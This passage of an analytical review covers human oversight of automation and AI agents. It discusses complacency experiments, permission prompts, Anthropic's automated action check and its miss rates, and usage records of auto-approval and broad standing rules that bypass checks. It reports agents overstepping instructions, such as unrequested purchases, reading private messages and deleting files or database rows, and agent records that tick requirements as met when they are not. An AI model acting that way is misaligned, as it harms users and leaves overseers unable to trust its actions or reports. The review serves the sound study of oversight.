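In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) measured people's trust and attention over three sessions. Seventy-five people tracked a target and watched a display with the help of a signalling system that was right 70 per cent of the time. From session to session, their trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the display less. The other two kinds of trust the researchers measured did not rise. The researchers described the system to some people as automation and to others as something more autonomous, but trust and attention changed in the same way in both groups.

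Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure helps people match their trust to what the system can do. But Wickens and Dixon estimate that a system with 70 per cent reliability is about as good as no system at all, so it isn't obvious that people should have trusted it more or watched it less by the third session. Something other than trust, such as boredom or greater skill at reading the display in a single glance, may also explain why they looked less.

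Trust can also rise without checking falling. In Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and other readings before accepting it. Among students whose aid made no errors for most of a two-hour session, trust rose over the first three half-hours, but they kept looking up almost all the relevant information, with no measurable decline. However, every fault came with a red warning light and required a decision, which is a much stronger prompt to check than a gauge with no alert.

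There is also good reason to think that poor monitoring increases trust. In the near-perfect system that Foroughi and colleagues studied, trust rose among people who missed the failures and fell among people who detected them. As far as people who missed a failure knew, the system had made one fewer mistake. Trust ratings collected at the end of such a session would therefore be higher among people who had missed more failures, even if trust had not caused them to miss any.

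Personality may account for part of the relationship too. A review by MITRE (2021), an American non-profit research organisation, describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system, managed fuel and tracked a target in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Students who had scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency to be complacent monitored the system less well. They also did worse at tracking, although they should have done at least as well as the others if they had just trusted the automation and turned to their manual work. Their complacency scores correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.596) and everyday lapses of attention (0.709), so the questionnaire may partly measure inattentiveness.

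Finally, people in the original experiments caught nearly every failure when they had no other task, however reliable the routine was. They had the same opportunity to learn to trust it as people with other tasks, but they kept watching. Trust may influence which of several tasks a person neglects, but these people had only one. On the evidence so far, trust based on a good record probably contributes to the decline in monitoring, and competing work contributes at least as much.

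### The first failure

A failure is especially hard to catch when it is the first one a person has encountered. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. It could explain part of the slow response in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment, where the aid's first omission delayed the students by 14 seconds and the second caused almost no delay.

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the effect of an early failure by giving half of their 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received a run of correct diagnoses and a final wrong one. Of those who had not seen an early failure, 20.4 per cent accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. The early failure also led students to check slightly more of the relevant readings for the rest of the session (97.4 per cent, against 92.0 per cent).

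Among students without earlier experience of a failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with three of 22 after twenty. The difference could be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that people become steadily more gullible with each success. It also suggests that having seen a failure matters more than the number of earlier successes.

Eleven students in the whole experiment accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not looked up all the information they needed. The other five had it on the screen, but four of them apparently looked at it without properly taking it in.

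The effect suggests that highly reliable systems are especially hard to monitor because people get less practice at catching failures than they would with a less reliable system. If a persistent failure starts once in a hundred weeks, a household will use the assistant for almost two years, on average, before the first failure, and may replace it before the second. Most of the failures the household has to catch will therefore be the first of their kind.

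But experiments probably exaggerate how much people learn from one failure. A student who notices the first planted failure learns about the aid, but also gathers that the researchers are planting failures. That gives the student a reason to expect another within the hour, which a household that finds one wrong payment in two years doesn't have.

### What helped in the laboratory

Varying the system's reliability had the largest effect in these experiments, raising detection from 33 to 82 per cent. This approach is hard to recommend, because the system's reliability varied only because it performed badly half of the time. An assistant that paid household bills this way would get half of them wrong every other month.

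Giving the task back to people now and then is more practical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people take over the gauges for a ten-minute block in the middle of a session with automation. When the automation resumed, they caught more failures than people who had used it without a break. This is an example of what engineers call adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during use. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues describe it as a proposed way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing drawbacks such as over-reliance and the loss of manual ability. An expert panel wrote in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) that adaptable automation can reduce complacency and maintain manual skills.

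For bills, this would mean paying by hand for one month a year. The person paying would relearn the usual amounts and account numbers, and might come across the gym membership the household had cancelled. The laboratory result doesn't show how long the benefit would last, because people returned to automation for minutes, not eleven months.

A third method is to let people experience failures during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students. The students used a version of the spacecraft simulation with an aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure that the students noticed. For the other half,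 the aid reported every fault during training.

In the test that followed, all the students worked for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth.

| | Warned about failures | Warned, and met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
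| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

The warning alone did little: four out of five students who received only a warning overlooked the first fault the automation missed. Experiencing that miss helped them more than the warning had, and they did almost as well as the others on the second. In effect, the training let students experience their first failure when it could do no harm. Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance.

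This is somewhat at odds with Thackray and Touchstone's explanation, which attributed their result to the instructions. But their students had to read the altitudes continuously for another reason, while the spacecraft students had to click on each reading they wanted to see and had two other small jobs. A warning may be enough only when people are already looking in the right place and don't have to make a separate effort to check.

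The training helped only with the kind of failure that people had experienced. When the aid misdiagnosed the fourteenth fault, 74 per cent of the students accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. Similarly, a household that has caught a payment for the wrong amount may start checking amounts and still not notice that an invoice never arrived.

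This can be reconciled with the finding that people treat a set of displays as one system. The displays that Foroughi and colleagues used did similar jobs and differed only in how often they failed, so people could tell them apart only by counting failures. Raising an alarm and diagnosing a fault are different jobs, so it is easy to remember which one failed.

A household could use the method by sending its assistant a fake invoice with the household's own account number and seeing whether anybody noticed the payment. Over time, these drills would need to cover invented suppliers, duplicate bills and missing bills. None of these researchers tried this, and they tested people straight after training or on the same day, so it is unknown how often a household would need to repeat the drills.

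### A few hours in a laboratory and months at home

These experiments differ from set-and-forget use in ways that do not all bias the results in the same direction. Participants sat in front of the system, knew their actions were being recorded and had usually heard that the system could fail. At home, most failures happen while nobody is in the room. The more reliable routine in the flight simulations failed about twelve times an hour, while a payment assistant may fail fewer than twelve times in all the time it is used. These particular differences probably make the experiments overstate how well people monitor automation in everyday use.

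In other respects, errors are harder to catch in the laboratory than at home. An engine gauge stayed wrong for about ten seconds, and a participant who was busy with the joystick for that time had no second chance to notice. A wrong standing payment appears on every statement until somebody stops it, so a household that misses it one month can catch it the next. The household can also choose a time to check without distractions, which puts it in a similar position to the participants who had only gauges to watch and caught nearly every error. The difficulty at home is getting anyone to check at all, and an experiment can't measure that when the researcher has already sat the participant down to do the task.

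The largest limitation of these experiments is their short duration. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, note that studies of trust in automation typically last only hours or days. They doubt that the conclusions hold for long missions such as deep-space exploration, where small early disturbances could make a crew's trust develop quite differently. The decline in monitoring that Bailey and Scerbo saw over three sessions might continue for months, or level off in the fourth. Thackray and Touchstone wrote in 1989 that definitive answers might require lengthy field studies, in which researchers introduce occasional failures while people do their real work or a highly realistic simulation of it.

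## Experiments in which people check an AI agent's work

An error in a program written by an AI agent can be harder to spot than an abnormal reading on a gauge, because the program can look right and run without an error message. Researchers have recently adapted the older experiments to this kind of work by planting an error in what an agent delivers, or in what it asks permission to do, and counting how many people catch it.

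### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues used their twelve interviews to design an experiment on how people check an agent's work. Several interviewees had interacted with an agent without examining what it produced. One said that even a long exchange could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. Another tried a few functions of a finished program and moved on without reading the code, and a third scrolled through YouTube while the agent wrote. Some said they looked properly only when something visibly failed. The researchers therefore wanted to know whether people find errors that cause no visible failure, and whether a visible failure makes them more careful afterwards.

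Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python each completed six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or totalling members' charges. A coding agent wrote its solution straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. Before participants could hand in the code, it had to pass automatic checks, which the researchers had told them covered only basic functions.

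The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. The rate was 27.8 per cent in the first round and 51.4 per cent in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

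People had a somewhat better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Participants also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught a defect (10.8 minutes, against 5.8). Some of that extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so it isn't a pure measure of care.

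People relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of the 71 cases. More often, they checked something that could not have exposed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would show it, because the balance should be zero.

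| How far participants got with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the automatic checks | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

In the first round, people produced the decisive evidence 15 times but failed to see what it meant four times. In the second round, they produced it 20 times and failed to see what it meant once. After the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks, only the gains in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant.

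Practice may explain the improvement, but participants also saw the results of their first three solutions between the rounds. One participant expected to pass all three, failed one, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". As in the older experiments with planted failures, people were learning about the experiment as well as the machine. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

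How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects they caught, but their programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The fix rate varied even more from defect to defect. Only one person in twelve fixed the defect in the task about class times, while nine in twelve fixed the one in billing. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers wrote.

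### After a visible failure

When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people look harder and that a single success may undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive, and it doesn't support a much stronger claim.

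The 11 cases came from only six people. The researchers report that people caught 40 per cent of the silent defects that followed a visible failure in the same round, which would be 14 of 35, but the catches in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's catch rate doubles to 18 per cent.

People caught 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should fall back to about that baseline, or four catches in 11, but it fell far below that. The apparent benefit of a fresh failure, a rise from 39 to 50 per cent, could also easily be chance.

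The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which one early wrong diagnosis kept students careful through as many as twenty correct ones. A possible explanation is that the students' early failure was the same kind they later had to catch, whereas here the automatic checks reported the first failure. A programmer who sees the checks catch an error may learn to trust them, which makes a defect that passes them easier to miss. Bahner and colleagues had also found that experiencing one kind of failure did not prepare people for another. Nobody has yet tested this explanation with AI agents.

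### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger test with a simpler task. The test was about the permission prompts that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, shows in manual mode. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text was different.

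The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. Their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated classifier, which reviews each action and can block it without human approval. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions.

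The testers added almost nothing to what the check caught. It let 116 of the commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those. Requiring commands to pass both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 of them, compared with 937 for the check alone. This calculation assumes that people would be no more alert if they saw fewer prompts, but they might well be.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so some may have recognised the command as dangerous and approved it anyway. On the other hand, they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. An automated check treats a command the same way whether or not the project is real, so the comparison favours the machine. Even if real stakes tripled the testers' catch rate, it would be 41 per cent, less than half the check's rate.

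Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures in the article announcing that the check would replace permission prompts by default. The article does not report how many harmless commands the check and the testers each refused in the experiment. This matters because a check that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that the check is the better safeguard, but noted that it would still have missed 11 per cent.

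The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may be habituation. The evidence would be stronger if the vendor had randomised when the dangerous prompt appeared, but Anthropic does not specify whether it did. If it did not, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things quickly from the start. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, still lists the idea that people review requests less closely as they add up in a session as a hypothesis for future research. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift in records of people reviewing agents' code, where commenting fell by 28 per cent as approvals rose.

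People checking an agent's work sometimes block many of the actions that overstep their instructions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked those seven 59.6 per cent of the time.

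Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Nearly two in five actions were out of bounds, the prompts described them in everyday language, and there were only 18 prompts to read. People may also have approved some out-of-bounds actions because they wanted them, whereas it is hard to see why anyone would want a clearly dangerous command. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. If that action is left out, the group blocked 68 per cent of the out-of-bounds actions.

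Yan also tried two ways of reducing the number of prompts. In one, an automated reviewer let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven, so they approved almost half of them even though the reviewer had flagged every one. The 89 per cent in Anthropic's test depends on the check being able to block a command by itself.

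The other group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only 97 of 245 overreaching actions (39.6 per cent). Most of their rules looked cautious, with 114 of the 140 set to "ask". But when the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already done the careful part, though Yan's design cannot show why this group approved more. The group reported feeling as much in control as everyone else.

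### Editing the plan and approving the steps

A user can also step in before the agent has produced anything. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an agent that writes a numbered plan and then carries it out one step at a time. The study assigned 248 people to four groups: one could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each step, a third could do both, and the last simply received the result. Everyone had the same six simulated everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a repair appointment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models behind the agents of 2026.

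Taking part in the agent's work did not improve people's judgement of it. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if they trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and group, 75 to 97 per cent of answers were calibrated on the three tasks with good plans, but only 3 to 27 per cent were on the three with flawed plans. Participants trusted nearly every plan, including those they could have rewritten. Approving the agent's steps did not help them judge the final outcome either.

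Of the 124 people who could intervene in the steps, 114 changed something at least once. Whether their changes improved the result depended on where the error was, as three of the tasks show.

| Share of tasks with a correct outcome | No involvement | Edited the plan | Approved the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange: the plan squeezed two transactions into one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
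| Trip to Japan: good plan, but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Alarm: good plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |

Editing the plan let participants correct a few of the currency exchanges, because the mistake was in the plan. Approving steps let them correct some of the trips, since they could compare the itinerary the agent had picked with the one they had asked for. But most people missed both errors, and editing introduced an error into an alarm that had been correct. Across all six tasks, no form of involvement reliably changed how many came out right.

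People who edited the plan were less confident in it, and people who approved steps were less confident in the outcome. Being involved also made the work more demanding. Some loss of confidence was justified, because only about half of the tasks ended correctly, but people became no better at telling which results to doubt.

Even when the plan was fully correct, the agent got the task wrong in 235 of 717 cases, almost a third, usually by filling in a wrong detail or failing to produce a valid action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The share of failures must be lower with current agents, but anyone who approves a plan and then stops checking is making the same assumption.

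### A clearer record of the work

After an agent finishes, the user usually gets a record of its steps, with screenshots and a summary. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a record format that would help people find errors. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, and ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm.

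In the first study, people ran several tasks at once with the ordinary record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the record that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, but there were only two. One participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

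The second study compared three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a mistake in a single step is easy to miss in a flowchart of that process.

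In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers using the ordinary record and four using the improved one, with two wrong answers in each set.

| | Ordinary record | Improved record |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
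| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The improved record raised accuracy by only two judgements out of 48, both on correct answers that participants would otherwise have rejected. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either record. With the improved one, they found errors faster but were also considerably more confident in the 11 wrong answers they accepted.

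The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as fulfilled, even if it wasn't, so a user who read the ticks was reading a summary of the agent's own claims. Participants could also repeat the task in a browser, and many did, which probably narrowed the difference between the two records.

Explanations can have the same effect. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 per cent of the wrong ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

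Some of the assertions came with a comment in plain English, but overall the comments did not help. Poor comments led to worse judgements than good ones, and raised confidence from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. The participants had been asked to check a few lines of code, with nothing competing for their attention, and they had not grown used to a reliable system.

When involvement helped people catch errors, they usually had something independent of the agent to compare its work with. The programmer who tested a charge and a refund knew that the answer had to be zero, and the travellers who rejected an itinerary had the original request in front of them. A plan, an explanation or a row of ticks gives the user more to read but no such standard. This interpretation fits the results, though none of the experiments was designed to test it. If it is right, a household should compare its assistant's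 weekly summary with the bank statement, and work out the expected total before reading the assistant's figure.

### Complacency with gauges and with agents

These experiments repeat some of the older findings on automation. People deal with obvious failures but overlook those that give no visible sign, just as Foroughi and colleagues' participants caught more false alarms than misses. Being familiar with the technology does not prevent this. Long runs of harmless prompts seem to reduce scrutiny, as long runs of correct automation did, although Anthropic's test cannot separate the effect of seeing many prompts from differences in the kind of person who gets through that many.

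In the flight simulations, people missed failures mainly when they also had other tasks. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had one task at a time and no other duties, but still missed three in five silent defects. Having no other tasks is enough for people to catch a failure that is visible on a display, but it helps much less when they have to think of the one test that would expose the failure.

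This makes "complacency" a doubtful name for much of what went wrong. Many of these participants monitored the agent a good deal, running examples, editing plans and opening screenshots. A few of Reichenbach's students had likewise accepted a wrong diagnosis with the decisive readings on screen. That kind of failure seems common with agents. More frequent checks would not have helped someone who kept running the same uninformative example, but knowledge of the task probably would have. This is a reason to worry about people who use agents for work they could not do themselves.

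Confidence is also harder to use as a warning when people check an agent's work. In Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment, low confidence may have prompted people to look more often. But an agent delivers a finished product along with reasons to trust it, and people who missed an error were often as confident as people who found one.

An agent that asks for permission waits until somebody answers, whereas the flight simulation kept running when a participant neglected an engine gauge. The user therefore has to respond to the prompt, but may do so without reading it. Reichenbach's students also had to respond each time, and they checked thoroughly, but they were answering a warning that something was wrong. Permission prompts usually appear when nothing is wrong. The agent's log will contain the same approval whether the user studies the command for a minute or presses the key out of habit.

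## Usage records: how oversight of AI agents changes with experience

Companies that run AI agents can see which actions their users approve, reject or interrupt. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and the people are doing their own work. But a careful user and a careless one can often produce the same figures.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed sessions with the coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, but users could switch on auto-approve for everything. Users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

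More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so users had not left most of this work running in the background.

Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in auto-approve reflects growing trust, but it did not measure trust. It also notes that new users get approval prompts unless they change a setting, so some may have needed time to set the product up as they liked.

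The heaviest users were also unusual. The auto-approve curve covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged nearly five a day. People who use an agent that much may have wanted auto-approve from the start. If so, part of the curve's rise would come from lighter users dropping out of it rather than from people changing their habits.

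### Complacency or a new way of supervising

These figures could mean that users grow complacent. They may tire of the prompts, switch them off and pay less attention, and interrupt more only because they now attempt harder tasks, where the agent makes more mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

The paper's preferred interpretation is that experienced users have changed how they supervise. Instead of approving every step, they watch the agent work and intervene when something looks wrong. A household could do the same by letting payments go out without approval and monitoring them in the banking app.

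The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this second reading than it seems. Users who object to an action can refuse it at the approval prompt, but once the prompts are off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users objected less often overall. Only a combined count of refusals and interruptions would show whether users objected less.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with errors. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent) or wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent). If the 32 per cent figure also applies to experienced users, they supply context or corrections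 in about 3 out of 100 turns.

Even a count of corrections would not show what share of an agent's errors users catch, because that also requires a count of the errors. Suppose the agent makes errors in 6 per cent of new users' turns and in 18 per cent of experienced users' turns, because experienced users set harder tasks. If every interruption caught an error, new users would catch five in six errors and experienced users only half, even though experienced users interrupt almost twice as often.

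Among Anthropic's employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall may have been sensible, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs fewer corrections, but these figures don't show whether employees had also stopped checking its work.

To separate the two readings, a researcher would have to follow the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and know when the agent went wrong. Active supervisors should interrupt soon after the first wrong step, even in sessions with auto-approve, while complacent users would discover errors only after the work was finished, or never. A company could test this by planting harmless errors, or by tracing later repairs to the sessions that made them necessary.

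Developers' own accounts give some support to both readings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers, in which 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and the researchers found no sign that they compensated with more safeguards. Only 20 per cent logged or audited what their agents did.

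Developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent), while 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer who interrupts often may therefore be good at noticing that the agent is building the wrong thing but still miss a command that deletes a folder.

The same person can also alternate between watching an agent closely and not watching it at all. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve daily users of agents at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, and eleven said they switched to other work while it ran, so at least nine did both. One had stopped an agent that was "looking at the wrong folder". But most found the running record of the agent's work hard to follow, and one who could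 not evaluate it said, "I basically trust it."

Watching becomes harder still when several agents run at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines records from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at the same time. Within OpenAI, nearly 29 per cent of users ran five or more at some point. Employees at the 99th percentile had agents working for a combined 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. Nobody can watch that much work as it happens. These users may inspect the results afterwards, but running time doesn't show whether they do.

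### Prompts, plans and standing rules

In August 2026, Anthropic published further figures for Claude Code. They have different denominators, so they cannot be combined to describe a typical user.

| What users did | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent proposed | 39% of plans |
| Started with permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |
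| Had written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had ever bypassed the checks, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |

A standing rule lets the agent run a whole class of commands without asking. A narrow rule might cover a program that tidies the layout of code. But many users allow any command that runs Python code, which can delete files or send data elsewhere, so the rule permits almost everything. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules nearly as broad, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The share of users with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

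The 97 per cent approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear, not those removed by rules or bypassed checks. The users who found prompts most tiresome have switched them off, so the rate no longer includes them. A high approval rate may also just mean that most requests are harmless. Better agents or different users could account for the rise from the earlier figure of 93 per cent, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

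The 39 per cent for plans shows that people do not agree to everything. A plan comes before the work starts, is written in ordinary language, and covers choices the user probably has an opinion about. A permission prompt interrupts work under way and often shows a technical command. This suggests that people read when they can understand the text and their answer can still shape the work.

Users may also learn little from reading a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Of these, 80 involved auto-approve, and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what the command would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, whatever the script contains. Someone who skims such prompts loses less protection than the approval rate suggests, because careful reading would not have revealed the danger.

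However, users could reject plans more often than permission prompts even if they paid equal attention to both. If a plan contains sixteen separate decisions and a user has a 3 per cent chance of objecting to each, independently of the others, that user would reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of single actions. People may also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, whereas a permission prompt asks only whether the agent may go ahead. Users who reject many plans do not necessarily reject the right ones, since participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted nearly all the flawed plans they saw.

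The developers' survey gives better evidence that people pay more attention to what an agent produces than to the actions it takes. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve several of the riskier kinds of action, such as destructive commands, without close review. They may be more careful in general, or having something concrete to read may help.

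### From prompts to an automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from permission prompts to automated review of the agent's actions, using the check that outperformed the 1,053 testers. Users who had set a different default kept it. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other apps.

The check uses a separate AI model, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification cannot affect the decision. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. The broadest standing rules do not apply while the check is on, because they would let commands skip it.

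An early version of the check let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. It blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic wrote that the check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

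Anthropic also compared the check with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (a score of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the check.

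The comparison is weak evidence of how much safer the check is, because it leaves out every session that was not flagged. Suppose each arrangement produced 24 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 sessions with the check and 381 with manual approval, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 2.4 per cent with the check and 6.3 per cent with manual approval. This could happen if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, since many flagged sessions would then contain no harm. Anthropic does not report what triggers a flag or how many sessions it graded.

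The users had also chosen between the two arrangements, because the check was not yet the default. Cautious people may have preferred it to having no safeguard, or people with long and risky tasks may have switched it on to avoid prompts, so the bias could go either way. The 6.3 per cent may also include commands that nobody had a chance to read, because in a session with manual approval, a harmful command covered by a broad standing rule would have run without a prompt. The check has the advantage of suspending such rules, but that is not evidence of how carefully people answer prompts.

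The change of default allows a better comparison, because Anthropic chose the date and many users who had never picked a setting moved to the check at the same time. Comparing harm in all their sessions before and after 14 August would avoid most of these problems. The article came out a week before the switch, so it could not include this comparison. The change also makes later usage records harder to interpret, because a session without prompts no longer shows that anyone chose to go without them.

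### The right number from the wrong method

Records of interruptions don't capture errors that nobody notices. Passi and Singh describe such errors in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society. They observed a team that tests how well coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents on set tasks and examines the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching them work.

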